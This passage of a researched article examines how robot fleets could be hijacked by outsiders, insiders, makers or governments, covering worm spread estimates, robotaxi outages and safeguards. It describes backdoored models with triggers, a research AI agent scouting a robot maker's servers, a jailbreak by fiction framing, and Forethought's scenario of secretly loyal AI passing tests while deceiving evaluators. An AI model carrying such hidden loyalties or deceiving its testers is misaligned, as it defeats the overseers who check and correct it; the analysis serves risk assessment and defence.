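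An attacker could also change the model itself. Laflamme says root access to a G1 allows this, as well as tampering with the robot's perception and switching off its collision detection. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or object, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. The change is hard to spot because a model consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them, as a programmer can with code.

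If an attacker breaks into one robot and alters its model, only that robot is affected. If the attacker instead alters the model at the maker, or alters a public model that the maker builds on, every robot that installs the next update receives the change, and the update carries the maker's genuine signature.

### How fast a worm could cross a depot

The three minutes reported from GEEKCon allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a depot holds 200 robots, all within radio range of one another, and that each infected robot infects one more every three minutes. The number of infected robots then doubles every three minutes, so that after *t* minutes it is

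*N* = 2^(*t*/3).

The number of infected robots doubles every three minutes, reaching 2 after three minutes, 16 after twelve and 128 after 21. The next doubling would exceed the depot's 200 robots, so the worm infects all of them in about 24 minutes. A larger depot adds little time. Infecting 2,000 robots would take 33 minutes.

These figures come from one reported infection and generous assumptions. If half of all attempts failed, the number of infected robots would grow by only half in each round, and the worm would take about 40 minutes to infect all 200. The worm's range matters more than its success rate. If the robots stood in one long row and each could reach only the robots next to it, a worm that started in the middle would advance by one robot in each direction every three minutes and take about five hours to infect them all.

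Somebody who noticed the worm early could save most of the robots in the depot. After 12 minutes, halfway through the spread, 184 of the 200 robots are still uninfected, and switching off the power or the radios would protect them. But a worm could spread without any visible effect and leave the robots working normally until a chosen date. It would then hardly matter whether the spread took 24 minutes or five hours.

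Among robots kept alone in separate homes, by contrast, the spread depends on the average number of other robots that each infected robot infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, *R*. When *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot infects an average of 1/(1 − *R*) robots, including the first, before it dies out. If one infected humanoid in ten came within range of another, *R* would be 0.1 and the average outbreak would involve 1.1 robots. With no other robot in range, *R* is zero and the worm cannot spread. *R* could be higher for robot vacuums, which are common enough that two of the same make may be in range of each other in a block of flats.

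Robots also move between places. A rented humanoid infected at a trade fair could return to a warehouse full of identical machines and infect them before they go out to other customers. Repair workshops and charging stations also bring robots together. A worm that dies out among robots in homes could therefore survive in a rental business, even if the rented robots spend most of their time apart.

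A worm also gives the attacker less control than a break-in at the server does. Offline robots can't receive new orders from far away unless infected neighbours pass them along, so the attacker has to prepare their behaviour in advance. The maker has less control too, because a UniPwn-style worm, unlike the Tesla break-in, has no central point to repair. Technicians might have to clean the infected robots one by one and keep them apart in the meantime, so that cleaned robots don't catch the worm again.

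### How many openings there are

A worm depends on flaws that an attacker can use without touching the machine, and most known flaws are of that sort. The Robotic Hacking Community, the DEF CON-linked group behind the new flaw database, assessed 1,134 published flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could use 897 of them, or 79%, over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. The 79% combines flaws that work at long range with flaws that work at short range, so it doesn't show how many would suit a short-range worm.

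The group could confirm fixes for only about half of the flaws specific to robots. Even after a fix is published, a worm could still spread among robots that don't have it installed.

In October 2025, INCIBE warned that the Vision 60, a four-legged military robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, did not check whether commands came from its real operator (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, 2025). An attacker who had recorded genuine traffic between the robot and its control tablet could imitate the tablet and gain full control. Operators can connect over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network, so an attacker might not need to be nearby. The robot's app also contained login details for its Wi-Fi and computer.

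INCIBE published a second notice under the same title in July 2026, after researchers found three more flaws in a newer version of the app. Besides the missing login on the control page, which let anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi steer it, these flaws let an intruder join a session unnoticed while the operator was in charge, or cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE stated in both notices that no solution had been reported.

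Neither notice describes an attack that passes from one Vision 60 to another, but the 2025 flaws provide nearly everything a worm would need. Anyone who takes the app apart can find the login details in it, the robot would accept them over Wi-Fi, and they gave full control of its computer. Whether one Vision 60 could use them against another is untested. That would depend partly on whether every robot has the same login details and whether a robot can join another's Wi-Fi while running its own. When INCIBE published the 2025 flaws, it had no record of anyone exploiting them.

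### Worms that find their own way in

Each attack described so far uses a method worked out in advance for one make of robot. A worm based on UniPwn could not have spread to another maker's robots, because they would not have had Unitree's key. A theme park with humanoids from three makers would therefore lose only some of them to such a worm.

An AI-driven worm could spread even between robots that don't share a flaw, as long as each robot had one of its own. The worm would carry or consult an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps. On each new robot, the agent would look at which machines were in range, search them for weaknesses and choose a method to suit each one, instead of relying on one fixed method.

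Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested part of this in September 2025. They installed an AI agent on a G1's own computer and had it target Unitree's servers. The agent mapped the robot's connections and confirmed that the Bluetooth flaw was usable. It then tried to log in anonymously to the servers that collect status reports from the robots, but the servers rejected its attempts. It prepared to try again with the robot's own certificate, but for ethical reasons the researchers did not let it take that step. Finally, the agent listed further routes, including the video stream and the update system.

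So the agent did the scouting and planning, apparently without setting off any alarm. It did not break into a second machine or copy itself to one, as a worm would. Alias Robotics concludes from the experiment that robots need AI agents to defend them, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it also develops the agent. Still, an agent that got from one robot into the maker's server would not need to spread by radio, because all the other robots take their orders from that server.

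Computing power is a practical obstacle. The G1's main computer has 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for a small language model but not for the models best at finding flaws. A worm on such a robot would have to use a stronger model elsewhere, over an internet connection that defenders could detect and cut. If the attacker rented the model from a company, the company could close the account. The attacker could avoid that by running a freely available model on their own server, but the robots would still have to reach the server. These limits are loosening as small models improve, and models of every size are much better at finding flaws than they were at the time of the G1 test.

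Speech might be a simpler way for a takeover to spread from one make of robot to another. An attacker with root access to a Unitree humanoid also controls its loudspeaker, and could in principle make it speak the misleading sentence to the robots around it. The G1's voice assistant uses OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to heise. If several makers build on the same few language models, a sentence that works on one company's robot may also work on a competitor's, even when the two share no other software. At GEEKCon the second robot was taken over by radio, so spreading by speech remains a conjecture. Anyone standing nearby would also hear it happening.

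## Could the person in control be the maker, the owner or an official?

Encryption and signing keys protect a fleet only from people who have no authority over it. If a maker's chief executive orders a harmful update, it will carry the same valid signature as a repair, so the robots will install it. Security monitoring may not detect it, since nobody has stolen a login and the update comes from the usual server.

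The main obstacle to such an order is the staff. One engineer has to write the update, another usually reviews it, and somebody has to sign it. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. The danger therefore depends on how many people must cooperate and whether machines could do their work instead.

An owner can also misuse a fleet. If a security company buys a hundred robots and orders them to follow a union organiser around a warehouse, that is misuse rather than a takeover, because the company is their rightful user. Makers and governments can take over a fleet, because they can access robots that belong to other people.

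### Musk's "robot army"

On a call with investors on 22 October 2025, Musk said his main worry about his voting power at Tesla was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted. He added that he wanted "not control, but strong influence" (Michigan Public, 2025). He wanted only enough votes for that, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane" (Bloomberg, *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*, 2025).

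Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* suggests that Musk's first choice of word, "control", showed what he really wanted, but this is a guess. Much of his anger on the call was about ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investment funds how to vote and had opposed his pay plan. By "army" he may only have meant a large number of robots. Optimus is a work robot for factories and homes, but Musk imagines one for every person on Earth, all running Tesla's software. Whoever directs Tesla would then have a way to reach all of them.

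In November 2025, shareholders approved the pay plan, which offers Musk up to 423.7 million new shares over ten years, according to DW. He receives them only as Tesla meets certain targets, one of which is to sell a million robots. A year later Tesla had met none of them, and meeting them all would give Musk only about 29% of the votes, according to Reuters' *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*. He already controls 85% of the votes at SpaceX, and analysts at Barclays estimated that he would have 56% of the votes in the combined company if the two merged. The companies had not agreed on a merger by 3 December 2026, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026).

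Owning shares in a company doesn't give anyone access to the signing key for its products, and an engineer with no shares may be able to send an update to every robot. But shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive can order staff to use the key. A chief executive who also holds a majority of the votes is protected from dismissal. With 29% of the votes, Musk could still be fired, which he said should be possible. With 56%, he could replace any directors who tried to fire him, and the remaining obstacles would be courts, regulators and his own staff.

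### Could machines replace the people who might refuse?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a general argument about this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They were concerned with the seizure of a whole country. They also assumed AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025, able to outdo top experts at strategy and hacking and to control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Their argument has four steps:

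1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
2. Advanced machines could do those people's work.
3. Somebody could make the machines loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
4. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power.

History supports the claim that rulers need cooperation. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where discontent after a military coup was so widespread that the new rulers eventually handed back power. He warned that sufficiently capable AI could remove this check too, by replacing the workers and officials whose cooperation a new regime needs. A robot maker's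 chief executive also depends on other people, because they can rarely write, test, sign and deliver an update alone.

Replacing people is harder with civilian robots than with military ones. A military robot that can do everything a soldier does removes one person who might disobey an unlawful order. Civilian humanoids often need a remote operator even for ordinary work, and most makers don't design them to fight. But even while the robots are still clumsy, AI could also replace people inside the company that makes them. If AI systems write, review and release the robots' software, a chief executive needs fewer people to agree to a hostile update, and fewer people could warn anyone.

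Robots that are openly loyal to one person are easiest to justify in an army, because the head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Few customers would knowingly buy a household robot that was loyal first to its maker's chief executive. But if a robot installs any software its maker signs, the maker already has final control over it, without having to train it to be loyal.

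An AI model with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests while serving somebody's hidden purpose. Forethought cites early demonstrations of models concealing their aims, although in April 2025 it judged such deception basic and easy to discover. The three researchers fear that a chief executive could replace engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, eventually including the systems that control military robots. Armies would test those robots, but a model built to deceive might pass, and the testers might have weaker AI than the company that made the model.

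A secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in civilian robots, because few customers can inspect a model. It would also be less useful there, because a maker that controls the update channel can send the hostile behaviour when it wants to use it, without hiding anything in advance. A secret loyalty is most useful against a buyer that has cut off the maker's access, as a cautious army would.

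Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, doubted that a minority of an army could defeat the majority. Davidson replied that a coup depends on what soldiers believe about one another. If 10% of the army seizes the right buildings and nobody objects in public, the rest may assume the new leader has wide support, even if most preferred the old one. Filan also suggested that AI systems as varied as people would be harder to use in a coup. Davidson thought 10% of them could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

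This reply is plausible for an army, because its weapons make resistance dangerous. It applies poorly to civilian fleets. Control of a tenth of a country's robot vacuums, for example, would not convince anyone that the government had fallen. Civilian robots fit another Forethought scenario better. In it, a government tries to break up a powerful company, and the company's chief executive orders a workforce of general-purpose robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. The robots provide factory labour and do not need weapons. Forethought therefore recommends the same safeguards for general-purpose robots as for military ones if somebody could quickly convert them to military use. Today's humanoids are far from able to manufacture such an army. Factories do not yet use them productively at scale, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*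 (2026).

### Employees with access

An employee can misuse a fleet without advanced AI. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. The dealership had fitted the cars with a device that let it shut them off remotely when buyers missed payments. The system worked as designed and the login was valid, but the former employee no longer had any right to use the system.

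The staff who prepare updates at a robot maker can affect many more robots than remote operators can, and the company can record what the operators do. Both groups may know which actions set off an alarm. An outsider who can't find a flaw in the software could instead bribe or threaten someone with access.

Forethought considers senior executives the most dangerous insiders at AI companies, because they can demand exceptions to rules that bind everyone else. It recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review all the code. It also suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing copies in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the model. Robot makers could adopt all of these measures now, although the fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty that was already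 in the model when training ended.

### Governments that can compel a maker

Officials can find it difficult to force a maker to help them, even with a court order. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to create software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way in and dropped the case before there was a final ruling.

In robotics, most of the concern is about China. Chinese companies accounted for 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The government therefore has legal leverage over companies with many robots abroad, at least for spying, but this doesn't show that it has ever ordered a maker to take control of robots.

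A test of electric buses in Norway gives better evidence of what a maker can do. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Yutong could reach each of its buses directly over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet. VDL had no such access because its bus could not receive updates wirelessly, so VDL also can't repair the bus's software remotely.

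Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter was more cautious, and its account doesn't describe anyone stopping a bus. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong says it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they don't affect the systems that control the vehicle. That is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply, unless Yutong means it doesn't use the access in this way. The test does not suggest sabotage. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), Yutong had done little to conceal the connection, whereas a maker planning a secret shut-off would have hidden it.

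The same reasoning applies to makers in any country. A Tesla in Oslo also takes updates from a foreign company, and the US government has legal power over that company. The technical access is similar, so for a Norwegian buyer the difference between the two countries is how much they trust each government and its courts.

The United States has since restricted foreign robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. The FCC (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots. The security finding behind the decision cited possible hacking and supply-chain risks, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The rule applies to every foreign country, but Morrison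 Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says it is widely understood to target China.

DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) reports that the rule blocks new models but does not affect the sale, import or use of models the FCC has already approved. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* adds that approved robots may keep receiving software updates that protect consumers until at least 1 January 2029. This exception is sensible because stopping the updates would leave known flaws open to outside attackers. But it also leaves the maker able to send software to every robot already in the country. The rule therefore limits how many more foreign robots arrive without reducing anyone's power over those already there.

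China announced restrictions of its own on 30 November 2026. The Straits Times reports that from 29 December, exporters will need licences to sell certain advanced humanoid and wheeled robots abroad, including those with both civilian and military uses. Both governments cite national security as the reason for their rules. The Chinese rule controls which robots can be exported, but it doesn't limit what their makers can do to them afterwards.

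### Checks on people with genuine authority

Forethought's central recommendation for military AI is that no single person should be able to direct enough systems to stage a coup. One way is to keep the ordinary chain of command, so that a general can reach a large force only through human subordinates who each control a small group of machines. Another is to require several people to approve any order to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto it. A robot maker could also require several people to approve updates and fleet-wide commands, and software can enforce this rule. At least one approver should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, because the chief executive's own employees may be unwilling to refuse.

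A maker could also publish a specification that states whose orders its robots should put first and which orders they must refuse from everyone, including the maker. AI companies already write similar documents, known as model specs, to describe how their models should behave. Staff could cite the specification when refusing an improper order, and customers could compare makers' specifications before buying. But publishing a specification doesn't prove that the robots' software follows it.

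Outside auditors would have to check the robots' software for secret loyalties. Forethought wants them to see the inside of the model, its training data, the code used to train it and the record of changes to that code, because somebody who only talks to the model may miss a secret loyalty. The checks also need to be repeated, since an update can replace the software that the auditors approved. If a maker sends out new software every month, an annual audit would be of little use.

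Buying from several suppliers limits how much any one of them can control. A city with robots from three makers in equal numbers would lose a third of them to one rogue chief executive. The protection is weaker if all three makers use the same company's AI model, a risk Forethought warns about with military suppliers. It also fails against a government with power over all three. The five leading humanoid makers are all Chinese, so buying from several of them would give little protection from the Chinese state.

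Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI model. This would protect the public only if the right person controlled the switch. In the Norwegian test, Ruter's worry was that the maker could switch off buses remotely.

Forethought accepts that a sufficiently powerful leader could remove these checks, but says that some, such as the terms of a contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also expects that many people who might seize power would do so only if it were easy, so even a removable check could deter them. This is less reassuring in a company where one person has most of the votes, because that person can change most of the internal checks.

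Customers can also control some safeguards themselves. Ruter found that the Yutong bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter began building a firewall to keep control local and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus. Yutong's chief executive can't remove these protections by giving orders to Yutong's staff. Ruter expects later buses to be harder to secure this way because their systems will be more closely integrated.

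## What could one person do with a commandeered fleet, and what would stop them?

A thief with a stolen login would command the same robots as a chief executive with a signing key. The harm either could do depends on how much the robots themselves have to do. Spying requires almost nothing of them, because they can carry on with their normal work and their owner may never notice. Stopping work is almost as easy, and whoever gives the order can demand money to reverse it. A hospital that has replaced its porters with robots can't quickly hire people to do the work instead.

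A robot can block a road or an exit just by stopping there, if it is too heavy to push aside. To damage property, it has to move, but it doesn't need much accuracy, since a large drone can do damage just by crashing. To injure someone, it must hit, trap or fall on them with enough force, and that force depends mainly on its speed and weight. A coordinated attack requires far more, because the robots would have to find their targets, cope with people who run, hide or fight back, and keep working together for hours.

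There is less evidence for the more serious harms. Researchers have shown that they could spy through other people's robots, and faults have stopped hundreds of robotaxis. So far, injury by a hijacked robot has been shown only in staged demonstrations, and a coordinated attack has been described only in scenarios.

### RAND's threat table

Vermeer and colleagues sorted the possible effects by attacker and severity, assuming that the attacker has the help of artificial general intelligence.

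| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Stalking, extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | (empty) |
| Organised group | Threats against rival groups | A string of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Adversary state | Threats against leaders, staff and families | A sustained campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

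They expect robots to make crime safer for the criminal, who could assault somebody without being present and would be harder to identify. They also imagine AI agents that could be hired to hijack robots, so a lone attacker wouldn't need to learn how.

The paper doesn't explain why the table's last cell for individuals is empty. A likely reason is that a state has money, staff, time to prepare and the ability to keep going once the victim responds. A lack of machine intelligence can't be the reason, because the whole table assumes it is available.

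An individual would therefore need a substitute for each of these. The attacker would need a single point of control over a very large number of robots, or an AI that could break into several fleets at once. The robots would have to be strong and dexterous enough to do serious damage without human help. An AI would have to comply with the attacker's requests and direct thousands of robots, giving each a task and changing the plan as things went wrong. Commercial models usually refuse openly violent requests, but Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin School, reports that his team got past such refusals by presenting a request as fiction. Finally, the attacker would have to keep control for longer than the authorities needed to take it back.

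No fleet meets all these conditions today, but RAND has rehearsed a version of the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a government's plans, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the attack is.

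### When fleets stopped by accident

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

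In those 11 hours, the cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only about half as many cars there. Waymo (2025) pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

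Workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of the emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Very few cars therefore caused the most serious delays on record. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* (2026), which summarises Fast Company magazine's review of public records. Waymo would not tell a city hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average for such incidents at about 20 minutes.

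The blackout also shows how hard it is for people to direct a fleet. Waymo's staff only had to answer a question about a junction, not steer the cars, yet a few hundred cars overwhelmed them. One attacker would manage far fewer, so directing a fleet in any detail would take AI.

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 had a different cause. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), 80 to 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis lost contact with the company's cloud servers, and their software stopped them where they were, on main roads. Several other vehicles ran into the back of them. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 stopped. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

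Roughly a tenth of Wuhan's driverless Apollo Go cars stopped, since the city had more than 1,000 of them, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The consequences lasted much longer than the fault. Baidu suspended the service the next day and had resumed it in three districts by 3 August, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). China also stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, which hit Baidu's competitors too, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

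After a failure, a driverless car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which in practice often means a standstill. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects cases in which stopping created a new risk, including one in which a driverless car reportedly kept police from reaching a mass shooting. If a maker cuts the link to a hijacked fleet, which is the obvious defence, the cars may stop in the road, as driverless cars did in Wuhan. An attacker who wants to block roads needs only to break the link. A mandatory Chinese standard, drafted in June 2026, would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves.

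Both companies still controlled their own servers, and nobody was trying to prevent the repair. If an attacker stopped the cars, especially through a software update, the cars might not restart until technicians had reached each one.

### How many stopped cars would block a city?

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated an attack that disables many ordinary connected cars at the same moment. They found that traffic can stop suddenly, without a jam building up first, if disabled cars happen to stand side by side across every lane. On a two-lane road, the probability of at least one such barrier is

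*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*²), where *p* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*).

Here *L* is the length of the road and *n* is the number of disabled cars in each lane. The distance *s* is 14 metres, or two car lengths including gaps. If two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are closer than that, no other car can weave between them. The term *p* is the chance that a given pair blocks the road, and there are *n*² pairs. With six disabled cars per lane on a one-kilometre road, *p* is about 0.028 and there are 36 pairs, so *P* is about 64%. Six cars would be fewer than 5% of those in a lane of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

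Vivek and colleagues then applied the general formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations began to fall sharply. That is about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, or 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of the street connections stayed open, although in one run 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood south of Central Park. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to the published results, disabling 20% of cars at rush hour would stop all traffic, and disabling 10% would stop emergency vehicles. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, told Fox News that cities without a grid, such as Boston, could fare worse because they have fewer alternative routes.

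No robotaxi fleet is large enough to do this to Manhattan. Waymo has about 4,000 cars spread across 15 cities. An attacker could more plausibly use a big carmaker's connected cars. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State, and in the model, stopping all of one maker's cars at rush hour has a better than 40% chance of causing citywide disruption. That estimate assumes every car of the make is connected and vulnerable, which is too pessimistic while older cars remain on the road. If the city's cars were divided among 20 separate networks, an attack on one of them would have less than a 10% chance of causing citywide disruption.

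The model places disabled cars at random and leaves them there. Real drivers would push cars aside or mount the pavement, so the model may overestimate how long a city would stay blocked. It may also underestimate the harm from a small number of disabled cars, because cars that stop at junctions obstruct more than one road, as happened in San Francisco. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) set its imagined attack in 2026. The largest robotaxi stoppage reported this year involved about a hundred cars and was not caused by hackers.

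### What would get in the attacker's way

Most humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge, and many robots spend much of the day switched off or in a dock. A flat battery would stop a robot from chasing someone, but it makes a blockage worse. About a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's traffic on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of charge and needed tow trucks, according to *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026). Doors and stairs confine many other robots to one room or floor. Better batteries will let robots run for longer, but those that can't open doors will still be confined.

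Differences between robot models limit an attacker in a similar way. A sequence of movements written for one humanoid may make another fall over. This obstacle is shrinking as a few makers take most of the humanoid market and AI gets better at adapting an attack to an unfamiliar machine.

Humanoid robots are also running much faster. The winning humanoid in Beijing's half-marathon took more than two and a half hours in 2025. In 2026 the winner took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Barez, an average of about 7 metres per second. It ran on a mapped course in its own lane, with a support crew behind it, so the result doesn't show that a robot could chase someone through a building. Robot hands have improved less, and a robot that struggles with ordinary factory work would also struggle with sabotage that requires skill.

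Robotaxis have the most reliable autonomy of any large fleet, yet they still fail in unusual conditions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was deliberately slowing all lanes of a freeway. On 20 November Waymo recalled its cars over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where people direct traffic. A hijacker who relied on the cars' own driving software would have the same problems, and an attack would quickly create the conditions that the software handles worst. Software updates are steadily reducing this obstacle. Since the blackout, for example, Waymo has been able to mark an area as without power, so that its cars there send fewer queries.

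People near a robot usually notice when it misbehaves, and can leave, unplug it or call for help. They are much less likely to notice spying. Noticing helps less if nobody at the company answers, and San Francisco officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond.

The maker can then cut access or withdraw the fleet, as Waymo did repeatedly in 2026. In May it paused service in six cities because of flooding (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). On 18 November it stopped its San Francisco service for the same reason (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). It also took its cars off freeways nationwide that day, after California had barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

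These cases show that a willing maker can withdraw thousands of cars quickly. A maker that has lost its servers or signing key may not be able to, and a chief executive behind the takeover would not want to. A regulator can still order robots off the roads, but the order won't stop them if whoever controls them ignores it. Even a willing maker might act too late. During the blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after the requests surged, while a prepared sequence of movements could be over in a minute.

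### A rough estimate

Suppose that someone takes over a fleet of 100,000 household or service robots. Half of them have power at that moment, the attacker can reach 60% of those, and 30% of the robots reached are near a person. The number of robots in a position to hurt somebody is then

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9,000.

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows which part of the problem each safeguard affects. Each row below changes only one factor.

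| Safeguard | Factor changed | Robots left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9,000 |
| Owners switch off idle robots | Powered: 50% to 25% | 4,500 |
| Robots do more of their work in empty rooms | Near people: 30% to 10% | 3,000 |
| One command reaches only a twentieth of the fleet | Reachable: 60% to 3% | 450 |

Dividing the fleet has the largest effect here because it can cut one factor by 95%. The other two can't be cut as far, since robots are of little use if they are switched off or kept away from people. Modest cuts still help because the factors multiply. Halving all three would leave 1,125 robots, an eighth of the original number.

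The attacker can raise these numbers by choosing when to attack. During a busy working day, 90% of the robots might have power and 60% of those reached might be near people, which would give 32,400 robots.

These figures are numbers of robots, not victims. If one in a hundred of the 9,000 robots injured somebody before people got away or the maker stopped it, 90 people would be hurt. If lower speed and weight cut that to one in a thousand, nine people would be hurt. An attacker who wanted to spy could use all 30,000 robots that have power and are reachable, and making them lighter would not protect anyone from that.

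### The case that accidents are the greater danger

Many robotics researchers worry more about ordinary failures than about hijackers. Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska made this case in Asia Times after a Unitree H1 humanoid lurched towards a woman in the crowd at a festival in China. They argue that robots able to attack someone intentionally are a long way off, and that blaming AI for such incidents distracts from the real causes. People often control these robots remotely, with little training, slow reactions and limited attention. The robots are built with gaps that can trap fingers, and few laws cover a walking robot in a public place. The remedies they propose include operator training, padding, barriers and signals that show what a robot is about to do.

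No malicious takeover of a fleet is known to have injured anyone, but accidents have already caused serious harm. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) examines a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. Before that crash, emergency crews had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work, and a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine in August 2023. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, cars from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox caused dozens of injuries to the companies' own test drivers in 2025, often by braking suddenly.

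A sceptic can add that a mass attack requires many unlikely things to happen together, while a single fault can cause an accident. Fear of hijacking could also lead to more deaths if it delayed the use of machines that are safer than people. Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's account of a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body.

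The sceptics are right about injuries today. Their evidence is a weaker guide to the future, because most accidents happen one at a time and a takeover would affect many robots at once. Even years of excellent crash records would not show whether someone could cause a disaster with one stolen key. The harm a takeover could do also grows with every robot sold, even though accident rates tend to fall as makers correct faults.

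The disagreement matters most for how makers spend their money. Lower speeds, lighter bodies and softer surfaces reduce injuries whether the cause is a fault or a hijacker, so both camps have reason to want them. Better protection for signing keys doesn't prevent accidents caused by faulty software, so a maker that looks only at its accident record would have little reason to pay for it.

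## How do speed and weight determine the injury a robot can cause?

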